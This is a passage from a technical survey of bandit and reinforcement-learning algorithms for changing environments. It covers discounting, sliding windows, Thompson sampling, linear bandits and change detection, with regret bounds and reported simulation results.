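Suppose a learner tries the bad arm N times over T rounds when nothing changes. Divided into blocks of length L, the run has T/L blocks, and an average block contains NL/T of those tries. If L is about T/N, a typical block contains only about one try, which is too little evidence to reveal the improvement reliably. The learner then loses reward throughout the block, for a total of order T/N. But N is at most proportional to the learner's regret in the unchanging game, because every try of the bad arm costs something. So

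(regret without the change) × (regret with the change) ≥ constant × T

and at least one of the two regrets must be of order √T or more. With constants left out, a learner whose regret over a million rounds is 100 under fixed rewards must have a regret of about 10,000 in the game with a hidden change. One that accepts 1,000 under fixed rewards can hope for 1,000 in the other. UCB-1's poor guarantee under change, mentioned earlier, follows from the same product, since its regret under fixed rewards is only logarithmic.

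Regret also has a √T lower limit when rewards are fixed, but for a different reason. In the worst case there, the arms are so similar that T rounds are barely enough to tell them apart, and the gap between them shrinks as T grows. In the game with the hidden change, the gap stays the same size, but an arm may change while the learner isn't trying it, and randomizing the choice of arm doesn't help. Wei and Srivastava give the lower limit for K arms and Υ breakpoints as order √(KΥT), so both forgetting algorithms come close to the best possible growth in T and Υ.

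An algorithm therefore has to retry bad arms to notice change. If a bad arm merely gives less reward, retrying it only loses some reward, but retrying is more serious if the arm can do harm.

### Two simulations

Garivier and Moulines tested the algorithms on a problem with three pass-or-fail arms and 10,000 rounds. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.3 throughout. Arm 3 starts at 0.4, rises to 0.9 at round 3,000 and returns to 0.4 at round 5,000. They set γ to 0.9975, which gives a memory length of 400 rounds, and used a window of about 1,200 rounds. For comparison, they ran UCB-1 and EXP3.S, a randomized algorithm for rewards that an opponent may choose.

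UCB-1 did best at the start and reacted quickly when arm 3 improved. It had tried arm 3 relatively few times by then, so the arm still had a sizable bonus and new rewards could move its average. When arm 3's reward rate fell at round 5,000, UCB-1 took a very long time to return to arm 1, because after about 2,000 rewards at a rate of 0.9, an average needs 8,000 more at 0.4 to come down to 0.5.

Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB both switched back much sooner. Ignoring the bonuses, the discounted estimate of arm 3 takes about 640 rounds to fall to 0.5, and the sliding-window estimate takes about 970. Overall, discounted UCB performed almost as well as sliding-window UCB, and both wasted less time around the breakpoints than EXP3.S.

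In the other simulation, arm 2 stays at 0.5 while arm 1 moves smoothly up and down between 0.1 and 0.9, so each arm is the better one for half of every cycle. Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB followed the cycles and had nearly equal regret. EXP3.S followed them less closely, and UCB-1 failed to identify the better arm. A lifetime average is little help here because arm 1 also averages 0.5 over a full cycle.

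These results somewhat favor the forgetting algorithms, because Garivier and Moulines chose settings that were roughly optimal for the run length and the number of breakpoints, information that a real program would often lack.

### When rewards drift under a variation budget

The breakpoint bounds depend on 1/Δ², so they work poorly when rewards drift. If one arm gradually overtakes another, the gap between them passes through zero and the bound on wrong plays becomes useless, even though wrong plays lose almost no reward when the arms are nearly equal. An analysis based on the variation budget V avoids this problem by bounding the lost reward directly.

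The required memory follows from a short calculation. Suppose the learner effectively uses the last L rounds. The mean rewards move by about LV/T in that time, so old data can cost it that much per round, or LV over the whole run. With K arms and L rounds of data, the learner can't reliably distinguish arms whose means differ by less than about √(K/L), which costs about T√(K/L) in total. Setting the two costs equal gives

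L = K^(1/3) (T/V)^(2/3)

and a regret of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3), which matches the lower limit described earlier. Wei and Srivastava set the memory length of discounted UCB to this L, or

γ = 1 − K^(−1/3) (T/V)^(−2/3)

With three arms and a million rounds, the budget formula gives a memory length of about 14,400 for V = 1, and the breakpoint formula gives 4,000 for a single jump. The budget formula gives a longer memory because it allows for the worst case for a given V, in which there are many small changes that take a long time to detect. The breakpoint formula works better when the changes are known to be few and large.

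Wei and Srivastava prove that discounted UCB achieves this T^(2/3) rate with an extra factor of ln T. Their versions with periodic restarts and with a sliding window don't have the extra factor. They attribute the factor to discounting never entirely cutting off old data. The weight on old data becomes negligible only after a number of memory lengths proportional to ln T, and their proof counts drift over that whole period toward the regret bound. Because this is an upper bound, it doesn't show whether any learner using discounting must actually lose that much.

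The window and restart versions also explore well-known arms less, because they use a smaller bonus taken from the MOSS algorithm. This bonus replaces the ln τ in the window bonus with ln(τ/(KNⱼ)), and it is zero for any arm that has at least an equal share of the tries, τ/K.

A budget doesn't specify when the change happens. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns that both have a budget of 3. In one, the change is spread evenly over the whole run, and in the other, it all happens in the first third. A constant γ suits the even pattern better. In the other pattern, rewards change three times as fast during the first third, which calls for a memory about half as long. Rewards then stay the same for the remaining two-thirds, but the learner keeps discarding good data.

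Wei and Srivastava ran two simulations with three arms that gave pass-or-fail rewards, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The success rates followed random walks with a total variation of 8.09 in one simulation and sine waves with a total variation of 3 in the other. All three versions of UCB that forget past rewards had lower regret than EXP3.S and a related algorithm that restarts, and the versions based on MOSS did especially well.

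Discounting is also harder to use when rewards occasionally take extreme values. Wei and Srivastava handle such rewards by capping each one at a limit that depends on the number of tries. But a discounted count can rise and fall, so the limit does too, and the program has to store the original rewards to reapply it. This removes the storage advantage of discounting, and Wei and Srivastava leave the problem open.

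### Thompson sampling with a discounted posterior

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates of each arm. Every round it draws one random value from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. An arm with little data has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw even if its average is low. This lets the algorithm explore without a confidence bonus.

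For pass-or-fail rewards, the standard choice is the Beta distribution. Starting from a uniform distribution, S successes and F failures give Beta(S + 1, F + 1), which has mean (S + 1)/(S + F + 2) and gets narrower as S + F grows. In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) add forgetting by multiplying S and F by γ for every arm each round, then adding the new result to the counts for the arm the learner played. If we ignore the starting distribution, an unplayed arm keeps its mean while its variance grows.

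With γ at 0.999, if logic has discounted counts of 20 successes and 80 failures and the program stops trying it, the distribution widens as follows.

| Rounds without a try | Discounted successes and failures | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of a draw above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 and 80 | 0.21 | 0.04 | negligible |
| 1,000 | 7.4 and 29.4 | 0.22 | 0.07 | about 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 2.7 and 10.8 | 0.24 | 0.10 | about 1.6% |
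| 3,000 | 1.0 and 4.0 | 0.29 | 0.16 | about 11% |

The mean rises slowly because the starting distribution, centered on 0.5, regains influence as the data are discounted. If draws for the rival arm are usually about 0.5, a retry is very unlikely after one memory length but likely within two or three. Discounted UCB, with the same γ, retried logic every 14 rounds. Discounted Thompson sampling therefore wastes fewer rounds while nothing changes but can take longer to detect that a neglected arm has improved. This fits Wei and Srivastava's simulations, in which it beat the other algorithms while the best arm stayed the same but lost more at each switch. It ended with higher regret than their window and restart versions.

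Shrinking the counts for every arm helps the learner detect when an arm it rarely plays has improved. An older method, Dynamic Thompson Sampling, discounts only the arm just played. Raj and Kalyani point out that this can fail when another arm overtakes the current best arm, whose own rewards haven't changed. The learner then observes no change in the arm it plays, and its distribution for the other arm never widens.

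Guarantees for Thompson sampling under change came later than those for UCB. Raj and Kalyani derive the exact probability of choosing the worse of two arms, given their current distributions, but do not prove a regret bound. One obstacle is that the usual proofs rely on a link between Beta and binomial distributions that requires whole-number counts, and discounted counts are not whole numbers. Qi, Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Discounted Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, avoided this by drawing from normal distributions. Each has the arm's discounted average as its mean and 1/√Nⱼ as its standard deviation, which is capped to prevent extreme draws for a forgotten arm. With γ = 1 − √(Υ/T), they prove a regret of order √(ΥT) · log² T. The constant in front includes e²⁵, or about 72 billion, so this bound too is useful for showing how regret grows, not for estimating its size.

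For the sliding-window version, Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, corrected errors in an earlier proof by Trovò and other colleagues. Their bound holds for any pattern of change. It depends on the number of "unlearnable" rounds, in which the means over the last τ rounds don't clearly favor the current best arm. More exactly, a round is unlearnable if the best arm's lowest mean in the window is no higher than some other arm's highest mean there. The number of wrong plays is at most of order

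(unlearnable rounds) + T ln τ / (Δ²τ)

with Δ now the smallest separation between the best arm and the others in the learnable rounds. Each breakpoint creates at most τ unlearnable rounds, so with Υ breakpoints the bound has the same form as the one for sliding-window UCB. It can also be much better. If algebra falls from 0.8 to 0.7 while coding stays at 0.5, every mean for algebra in the window is still above every mean for coding, and the breakpoint creates no unlearnable rounds at all.

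Qi and colleagues ran experiments of 100,000 rounds, divided into ten stationary periods with success rates redrawn at random for each. The discounted and sliding-window versions of Thompson sampling performed almost identically. With many arms, both still did well, but discounted UCB had nearly linear regret because its exploration bonus was too large. Its memory length was 400, which leaves about 13 discounted tries per arm when there are 30 arms. At that count the bonus is about 1.1, more than the largest possible difference between two success rates, so the algorithm has to cycle through nearly all the arms.

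When rewards drifted smoothly, the window version of Thompson sampling generally beat the discounted one. Plain Thompson sampling, which gives all past rewards equal weight, did very well in the mildest test, where rewards followed a sine wave so slow that 10,000 rounds covered only about a sixth of a cycle.

### A 2025 comparison in which discounting lost

*An Empirical Comparison of Forgetting Mechanisms for UCB-based Algorithms* (Chen, 2025) compared the methods on rewards drawn from real data. One dataset contained movie ratings from one to five stars, with nine groups of users as arms. The other contained clicks on 80 items in an online fashion store. Every run lasted 100,000 rounds. In the abrupt tests, the two best and two worst arms exchanged rewards at rounds 30,000, 45,000, 60,000 and 90,000. In the gradual tests, the same arms exchanged rewards smoothly during two periods. Other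 tests had no change.

Chen also tested a combined algorithm that computes a discounted index and a window index for each arm and uses the larger. The figures are average total regret over three runs.

| Test | UCB-1 | Discounted UCB | Window UCB | Combined (larger index) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, no change | 4,718 | 5,289 | 1,525 | 2,105 |
| Movies, abrupt | 5,763 | 6,377 | 4,299 | 2,511 |
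| Movies, gradual | 5,612 | 6,126 | 2,473 | 3,187 |
| Clicks, no change | 2,175 | 2,183 | 2,157 | 2,183 |
| Clicks, abrupt | 2,180 | 2,189 | 1,772 | 1,991 |
| Clicks, gradual | 2,177 | 2,185 | 1,970 | 2,120 |

Discounted UCB did worse than plain UCB-1 in all six tests, including the four in which rewards changed. On the click data the differences are tiny, at most nine in about 2,180, and comparable to the variation between runs. If the rounds were split equally among the 80 arms, each arm would be tried 1,250 times, and UCB-1's standard bonus would still be about 0.14. Click rates are usually far lower than that, so the bonus is much larger than the differences between arms, and the choice of algorithm matters little. The losses on the movie data are larger, at 500 to 600, but they come from only three runs, and the standard deviations between runs range from about 180 to 630.

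Chen concludes that discounting suffers from a "fundamental learning failure", because its regret grew linearly even when nothing changed. Theory does predict this linear growth. With a constant γ, the bonus of a neglected arm doesn't stay low, so the learner keeps exploring and adding to its regret. But the same is true of Garivier and Moulines' sliding window with a constant τ. The amount of regret depends heavily on γ, and Chen neither reports the value used nor searches over different ones. Chen set the window size using the number of changes in the test, and acknowledges that this gave the window version an advantage that real systems wouldn't have.

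The window algorithm also differs from the one that Garivier and Moulines analyzed. Chen's keeps the most recent rewards of each arm separately, however old they are. An arm therefore loses no data while the learner plays other arms, and its bonus doesn't grow as its tries age. This probably explains much of the low regret when nothing changes, since forgetting alone shouldn't beat UCB-1 by a factor of three. Separate windows also suit the tests, because every exchange makes the best arms worse. The rewards of the arm being played fall, and the learner starts trying others. If the best arm stayed the same and a neglected arm became better than it, the separate windows wouldn't cause the learner to try the neglected arm again.

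## Discounting in linear bandits and reinforcement learning

The bandit algorithms described so far learn about each arm separately, so each additional arm leaves less data for the others, which is why discounted UCB struggled with many arms. A service that recommends articles or chooses among language-model answers can face thousands of options, many of them new. To keep up with change, it has to use what it learns from one arm to judge the others.

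### Arms that share features

In a linear bandit, each arm comes with a feature vector x, a list of d numbers that describe it. The arm's mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

mean reward at round t = xᵀθₜ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d

The weights θₜ are unknown, apply to every arm, and may drift.

Suppose the training program scores each problem by its algebra content and its logic content, and the weights are 0.5 and 0.2. A pure algebra problem has features (1, 0) and a success rate of 0.5, and a pure logic puzzle has features (0, 1) and a rate of 0.2. A word problem with features (0.6, 0.8) has a rate of 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46. Each result on a word problem is evidence about both weights, and the program needs to estimate only two numbers even if it has 10,000 different problems. If success rates don't follow a weighted sum of the features, more data won't fix the estimates.

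To estimate the weights, the program looks for the θ that best fits past rewards, with recent rewards counting most. It minimizes

λ‖θ‖² + Σₛ γ^(t−1−s) (xₛᵀθ − rₛ)²

where rₛ is the reward in round s and λ is a small constant that keeps the estimate stable while there is little data. This has an exact solution that the program can update every round. It stores a d × d matrix A, which summarizes the features of the arms it has played, and a vector b, which combines those features with the rewards:

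A ← γA + xxᵀ + (1 − γ)λI

b ← γb + rx

estimate θ̂ = A⁻¹b

Here xxᵀ is the table of all products of two features, I is the identity matrix, and the last term in the first line restores the part of λI that discounting removes. Russac, Vernade and Cappé built a bandit algorithm, D-LinUCB, on this estimate in *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (2019). ParetoBandit, a system that routes requests among language models, also discounts the data used to fit a linear model.

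The simplest version of the algorithm plays the arm with the highest xᵀθ̂ + β√(xᵀA⁻¹x), where β controls how much it explores. If each arm has a single feature of its own, A holds the discounted count Nⱼ of each arm j plus λ. The bonus is then β/√(Nⱼ + λ), which is similar to the bonus in discounted UCB.

When arms share features, the program has an uncertainty for each direction in feature space instead of for each arm. Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 1, and the program has discounted counts of 50 each for pure algebra and pure logic. If it then plays only algebra, the uncertainty √(xᵀA⁻¹x) changes as follows.

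| Rounds of algebra only | Algebra | Logic | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Without discounting, the uncertainty about logic would stay at 0.14, but discounting makes it rise toward a ceiling of 1/√λ, its value before any data. The program can reduce it again without a logic puzzle. After the 500 rounds, one word problem cuts it from 0.87 to 0.71.

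### An error in the proofs

The path length P, the total distance that θₜ travels over the run, measures drift and corresponds to the variation budget. Cheung and colleagues, who first studied drifting linear bandits, showed in 2019 that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order d^(2/3) P^(1/3) T^(2/3). They also claimed that a sliding window achieves this rate. Similar claims followed for D-LinUCB and for periodic restarts, so the problem appeared to be solved up to logarithmic factors.

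The upper bounds all relied on the same faulty step. Touati and Vincent (2020) reported it, with counterexamples, in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) corrected it in *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits*, an early version of which had the same error.

The faulty step concerns bias. With a single arm, the estimate is an average of past rewards, so if the mean has moved by 0.1, the bias is at most 0.1. The proofs assumed the same of θ̂, but least squares can magnify drift. Suppose the program plays an arm with features (1, 0) many times, θ₁ then falls by 0.1, and the program switches to a nearly identical arm with features (0.98, 0.2). The old data overstate the first arm's reward by 0.1, while the new data are accurate for the second. The only estimate that fits both has θ̂₁ too high by 0.1 and θ̂₂ too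 low by 0.49. A drift of 0.1 has produced an error of 0.5, and the program will badly underrate any arm that depends on the second feature.

The repaired proofs allow the drift to grow by a factor of up to √(dL/λ), where L is the number of rounds in memory. With constants and logarithms left out, this changes the regret bound from

LP + dT/√L to √d · L^(3/2) P + dT/√L

The first term comes from using old data and the second from having too little data. Balancing them used to give L = (dT/P)^(2/3) and the T^(2/3) rate, but now gives L = d^(1/4) √(T/P) and a regret of order d^(7/8) P^(1/4) T^(3/4).

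For a million rounds with ten features and P = 1, the claimed regret bound was about 46,000, with a memory of about 46,000 rounds. The repaired bound is 237,000, with a memory of 1,800 rounds. If the program keeps the longer memory, the repaired bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. The correction therefore also affects the choice of γ, at least for anyone who sets it from the theory.

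The algorithms did not change, and their regret may be lower than the corrected bounds. Zhao and colleagues also proved that restarting an ordinary linear bandit algorithm at regular intervals gives the same guarantee with less computation than D-LinUCB.

### A simpler discounted algorithm

D-LinUCB computes its bonus from two matrices, one with weights γ^k and another with weights γ^(2k), because the noise in a weighted average depends on the squares of its weights. *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits* (2023) removed the second matrix. In an extended version that also covers Markov decision processes, Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) simplified the proof. They multiply each past feature vector and its noise by the square root of the observation's weight. Since no weight exceeds 1, this never makes the noise larger, so a standard inequality for undiscounted linear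 bandits applies directly.

Using a single matrix makes the bonus larger than necessary. For one arm played every round at γ = 0.99, the bonus is sized for an average of about 100 rewards, but the estimate has the variance of an average of 199. For the same β, this makes the bonus about 1.4 times as large as it would be with two matrices. The difference affects only the constants in the regret bound.

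The simpler analysis helps more when rewards are not linear. In a generalized linear bandit, the mean reward is a curve applied to xᵀθₜ, such as the S-shaped logistic curve, which keeps success rates between 0 and 1. The bounds then depend on the curve's steepest slope k and its shallowest slope c. If xᵀθₜ reaches 5 on the logistic curve, c is about 0.0066, so a factor of 1/c multiplies the bound by about 150. In self-concordant bandits, a subclass that includes the logistic case, the curve's slope changes at a limited rate. The previous and new bounds for discounted algorithms, omitting logarithms, are as follows.

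| Rewards | Previous bound | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, drifting | d^(7/8) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) | d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Generalized linear, drifting | (k²/c) d^(9/10) P^(1/5) T^(4/5) | (k^(5/4)/c^(3/4)) d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Self-concordant, drifting | (k²/c) d^(9/10) P^(1/5) T^(4/5) | (k^(5/4)/c^(1/2)) d^(3/4) P^(1/4) T^(3/4) |
| Self-concordant, Υ breakpoints | c^(−1/3) d^(2/3) Υ^(1/3) T^(2/3) | d^(2/3) Υ^(1/3) T^(2/3) |

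The improvement in the first row comes only from a better choice of γ, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and D-LinUCB could use the same value. This choice, γ = 1 − √(P/(dT)), gives a memory length of about 3,200 in the example with ten features and lowers the regret bound from 237,000 to 178,000.

The lower limit is still 46,000. In general the gap is a factor of (dT/P)^(1/12), which grows slowly. MASTER, an algorithm that restarts when it detects a change, achieves the T^(2/3) rate, but its proof requires the set of arms to stay fixed. A system that chooses among freshly written answers has new arms in every round. Discounting can handle changing arms, but Wang and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve the optimal rate in that setting. The formula for γ also requires knowing P in advance, though a second bandit that picks among settings can remove this requirement without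 worsening the rate.

### When only part of the reward changes

Discounting A raises uncertainty in every direction the program isn't currently testing, but often only part of the reward has changed. For example, a user who switches from wanting concise answers to wanting detailed ones still cares about accuracy, and a program that forgets everything has to relearn that. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) propose forgetting only where predictions have gone wrong.

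They first calculate how much unnecessary uncertainty uniform discounting can add. If rewards shift in s of d directions, and the learner is about equally certain in all of them, discounting has to add d/s times as much uncertainty in total as a method that targets the s directions. Their network has 128 features, and they guess that about five directions typically shift, so the ratio is roughly 25. This ratio measures added uncertainty and is a poor guide to how much reward the learner would lose.

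PEARL uses a small neural network to turn a user and a candidate answer into features, and keeps a matrix A over those features. For each user it also tracks ε, the recent average size of its prediction errors. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks the answer with the highest predicted rating plus 4ε√(xᵀA⁻¹x), so it explores more for users it has been predicting badly.
2. After seeing the rating, it lowers its uncertainty along the features of that answer, as an ordinary linear bandit would.
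3. If the prediction error exceeds ε, and ε exceeds 0.05, it adds 0.01 × error² × xxᵀ to A⁻¹. This raises uncertainty again along those features only, and a cap keeps it from exceeding its starting level.
4. It sets ε to 0.3 times its old value plus 0.7 times the new error.

The last step is itself a discounted average, with a memory length of only 1.4 of that user's ratings.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After some initial training, they inverted the ratings of half the users, so that those users' favorite answers became their lowest-rated. The rewards below, on a scale from 0 to 1, are averages over 20 runs.

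| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Restart A when errors are high | 0.621 |
| PEARL without step 3 | 0.616 |
| Discounted A, γ = 0.999 | 0.614 |
| No exploration | 0.601 |
| Discounted A, γ = 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Discounting at 0.999 did no better than leaving out step 3, and at 0.99 it did worse than a program that never explores. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy conclude that there is no middle ground between too mild and too aggressive, but they tried only these two values, which are far apart. In a direction that the program never observes, 1,000 rounds of discounting multiply the squared uncertainty by 2.7 at γ = 0.999, 150 at 0.995 and about 23,000 at 0.99, if nothing caps it. Mild discounting also has little time to work in this setup, because the program rebuilds the matrix each time it retrains the network, about every 1,000 rounds.

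The comparison is also narrower than it looks, because even the version without step 3 estimates rewards from a sliding window. The network retrains on at most the 2,000 most recent results. The methods differ mainly in how they discount the certainty gained from past results, and hence in how they explore.

The experiment inverts all the preferences of some users and leaves the other users unchanged, so it doesn't test the case that motivated directional forgetting, in which one of a user's preferences changes and the rest stay the same. Step 3 added 0.025 to the average reward when half the users changed, but only 0.002 when a quarter did, and 0.002 in a test where preferences shifted gradually. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on recognizing surprises, since a version that raises uncertainty after every rating scored 0.637.

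The data are also limited. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy kept 5,011 of about 27,000 interactions, those with four candidate answers and clearly different ratings, and replayed the test interactions ten times. After a single pass with half the users inverted, PEARL had no significant lead over the program that never explores. A real service can't replay its users' visits, so the one-pass result is probably the better guide to its early performance.

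### When transitions drift too

In a Markov decision process, old data can also mislead because the effects of actions have changed, even if the rewards haven't. Suppose a car has to climb a hill and its engine gradually loses power. The reward for reaching the top stays the same, but an action that used to get the car there no longer does. The values estimated from old data are then outdated for every state on the way up.

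Touati and Vincent extend discounted least squares to this problem. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features of the state and action, and that the learner acts in episodes of H steps. Before each episode, the algorithm works backward from the last step to the first. At each step it fits a linear function to the rewards seen there plus the estimated value of the states that followed, with past episodes discounted by age. It then adds a confidence bonus and moves one step earlier. Over M episodes, the regret is at most of order

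d^(5/4) H² V^(1/4) M^(3/4)

where V is now a budget for changes in both rewards and transitions. The exponent of 3/4 is the same as in the repaired bounds for linear bandits, which are the special case H = 1.

Discounting no longer saves storage here, because the value of a past state depends on the learner's current estimates of what comes later. Before each episode, the algorithm has to revalue every state it has reached, so it must store them all. Total computation therefore grows with the square of the number of episodes. Restarting at regular intervals, which other researchers proposed at about the same time, achieves the same regret without storing the full history.

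Linear mixture models combine known transition models using unknown weights that drift. For these models, an earlier sliding-window algorithm has regret of order HdV^(1/4) T^(3/4), where T is the length of the run, and Wang and colleagues prove the same bound for discounting. The lower bound is of order d^(5/6) H^(2/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3), so a gap remains here too. Wang and colleagues also give the first such regret bound for a model that passes the weighted sum through a softmax, a function that always produces valid probabilities. This bound has the same form, with an extra factor for how far the softmax departs from a straight line.

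### The replay buffer as a sliding window

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the linear function with a neural network, and most of these guarantees no longer apply. Many algorithms, including Deep Q-Networks (DQN) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), store each step's state, action, reward and next state as an entry in a replay buffer. The network trains on random samples from the buffer, and once the buffer is full, each new entry replaces the oldest one. A full buffer of τ entries is therefore a sliding window of τ steps, and it drops entries by age alone, even those that record catastrophes.

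Practitioners usually choose the buffer size assuming a fixed environment. In *Space-sampled Value Decay*, Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026) ran DQN and SAC with standard tuned settings in environments that drift. In one test, the buffer could hold the entire million-step run, so it never dropped anything. In another, called ChooseBox, the agent had to pick up the correct one of two boxes, and the correct box switched every 500,000 steps. The buffer again held a million steps, so from the middle of the two-million-step run onward, it always contained equal amounts of experience from two opposite reward rules.

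A shorter buffer would solve only part of the problem. Sliding-window UCB retries any arm that has dropped out of its window, but a neural network has no such rule. After the buffer drops the last visit to a state, the network still assigns that state a value, which may be left over from old training or arbitrary.

Störck and colleagues address this by making unvisited states lose their old values. During training, their method samples states at random from the whole state space, whether or not the agent has visited them, and nudges their estimated values toward a baseline b:

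Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + ηb

where Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s. They took the idea from models of how rodents choose between options, in which the value of an option fades while the animal isn't choosing it. After n such updates, the old value has weight (1 − η)^n, the same geometric decay as in discounting. At η = 0.015, half of it is gone after about 46 updates. Here the estimate itself fades, whereas discounted UCB only makes it less certain. With a neural network the decay is only approximate, because the method works through an extra term in the training loss.

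The decay helps only if the baseline is closer to the truth than the outdated value is. Störck and colleagues show that, for a state the agent hasn't visited, their error bound is lowest with complete forgetting if the baseline is closer and with no forgetting if the outdated value is closer. An intermediate η is a compromise for cases where nobody knows which is closer.

They tested the method in six drifting environments, with ten runs each. They compared it with the base algorithm (DQN or SAC), with a penalty that pulls the network's weights toward their initial values, and with PPO. PPO is a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience with its current policy, trains on it and then discards it. The figures are average returns over the whole run, and higher is better.

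| Environment and what changes | Base | Base with value decay | Weight penalty | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, weaker push | 98.9 | 394.3 | 108.3 | 475.5 |
| MountainCar, weaker engine | −187.3 | −177.3 | −171.9 | −147.8 |
| InvertedPendulum, lighter cart | 945.0 | 984.1 | 901.1 | 860.1 |
| Lunar lander (discrete), target switches | −280.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 | 24.1 |
| Lunar lander (continuous), target switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
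| ChooseBox, correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on the base algorithm in all six environments. But PPO, which wasn't designed for drift, had the highest return in three, compared with two for value decay. PPO keeps no old transitions with outdated rewards, and in these tests that was often enough for it to do well. However, it failed to learn ChooseBox, and its return on InvertedPendulum dropped sharply late in training. Value decay had the best average rank, 2.0 to PPO's 2.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

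Forgetting may not explain all of the improvement over the base algorithms, because value decay also helped in most of the same environments when nothing drifted. In MountainCar, every step gives a reward of −1, so all true values are negative, yet DQN's estimates near the goal became large and positive. Value decay limits this overestimation by pulling values toward zero, whether or not the environment changes. DQN also explores less as training goes on, and Störck and colleagues think this is probably why it failed to adapt.

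The method must generate valid states, which was easy in these tests because most environments had a few measurements with known ranges and ChooseBox had only 2,016 possible arrangements. It is much harder when the agent sees camera images, because a random grid of pixels almost never shows a scene that could occur.

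## Setting the discount when the rate of change is unknown

Each formula for γ so far contains a quantity that nobody knows before the run starts, such as the number of breakpoints, the variation budget or the drift per round. A rough guess is often good enough. In the breakpoint analysis, with constants left out, a memory of L rounds adds T/L to the regret through repeated exploration and ΥL through slow recovery. A memory c times too long or too short therefore multiplies the lowest achievable total by (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 for a factor of two, about 2.1 for a factor of four and about 5 for a factor of ten. Because the best memory depends on the square root of Υ, misjudging the number of breakpoints by a factor of 16 makes the memory wrong by only a factor of four, which about doubles the regret.

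A program that runs unattended for months under unmeasured changes could easily be further off than that. Researchers have developed several ways to set the memory length from the data instead.

### A second bandit that chooses the memory

If the program sees the same rewards whatever it does, it can simply run several discounts side by side and keep the one that best predicts the next reward. In a bandit this doesn't work as well, because each setting would have chosen different arms and so seen different rewards. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu proposed to treat the settings themselves as arms, a method known as bandit-over-bandit. Wang and colleagues describe it as a wrapper that works with sliding windows, discounting and restarts alike. With windows, it goes as follows:

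1. The program divides the run into blocks of H rounds and draws up a short list of windows, for example 1, 2, 4 and so on up to H.
2. At the start of each block, an upper bandit picks a window, and a fresh lower bandit plays the whole block with it.
3. At the end of the block, the upper bandit receives the block's total reward and updates its preferences.

The upper bandit is EXP3, a close relative of EXP3.S, because the reward from a given window can change in any way from block to block. The list of windows can be short, since a window that is off by a factor of two performs only slightly worse.

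With J windows and T/H blocks, each yielding up to H in reward, the upper bandit's regret is about H√(JT/H), or √(JTH), which favors short blocks. But the lower bandit restarts in every block, so its memory can't be longer than H rounds, and with a memory of that length, noise adds about T/√H in regret. Ignoring J, the two sources of regret are equal at H = √T, where each is T^(3/4).

For linear bandits, the repaired bounds were already of order T^(3/4), so not knowing the drift doesn't worsen the rate. For ordinary bandits, it does worsen the rate. Over a million rounds with V = 1, and leaving out constants and the number of arms, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, compared with 10,000 for a learner that knows V. The best memory is 10,000 rounds, but the blocks are only 1,000 rounds long. Compared with a learner that knows V, the method therefore does worst when rewards change slowly and a long memory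 would help most.

The upper bandit also learns slowly. The total of the 1,000 pass-or-fail rewards within a block has a standard deviation of up to 16, so if one window earns 0.01 more per round than another, the bandit needs about 20 blocks with each window to detect the difference with any confidence. EXP3's guarantee is relative to the best single setting for the whole run, so it is weak if the rate of change itself changes halfway through.

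### Detecting changes and restarting

A learner can also keep all its data until a statistical test finds a change, then discard the old data and start again. Three well-known bandit algorithms do this, each with a different test.

CUSUM-UCB (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2018) uses an arm's first few rewards after a restart as a baseline. It then adds up how far later rewards lie above or below the baseline, minus a small allowance each time. While nothing changes, the allowance pulls the sum back toward zero. After a change, the sum climbs until it crosses a threshold.

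M-UCB (Cao and colleagues, 2019) takes an arm's last w rewards and compares the average of the newer half with that of the older half. With w = 200 and a success rate near 0.5, the difference between the halves has a standard deviation of 0.07 even when nothing has changed, so a shift of 0.3 stands out clearly but a shift of 0.1 does not.

GLR-klUCB (Besson and colleagues, 2022) considers every way of splitting an arm's history in two and computes how much better two success rates fit the rewards than one. For n rewards split after the first s, the score is

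s · kl(p₁, p) + (n − s) · kl(p₂, p)

where p₁ and p₂ are the averages before and after the split, p is the overall average, and kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how badly a success rate of b fits data with an average of a. The algorithm restarts if the highest score over all splits exceeds a threshold, which grows slowly with n.

Suppose the threshold is 12 and an arm has a long history at a success rate of 0.5. If the rate drops to 0.2, each new reward adds about 0.19 to the score, so the test needs about 62 rewards to detect the change. If the rate drops only to 0.4, each adds about 0.02, and the test needs about 600. As a rule, the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the change.

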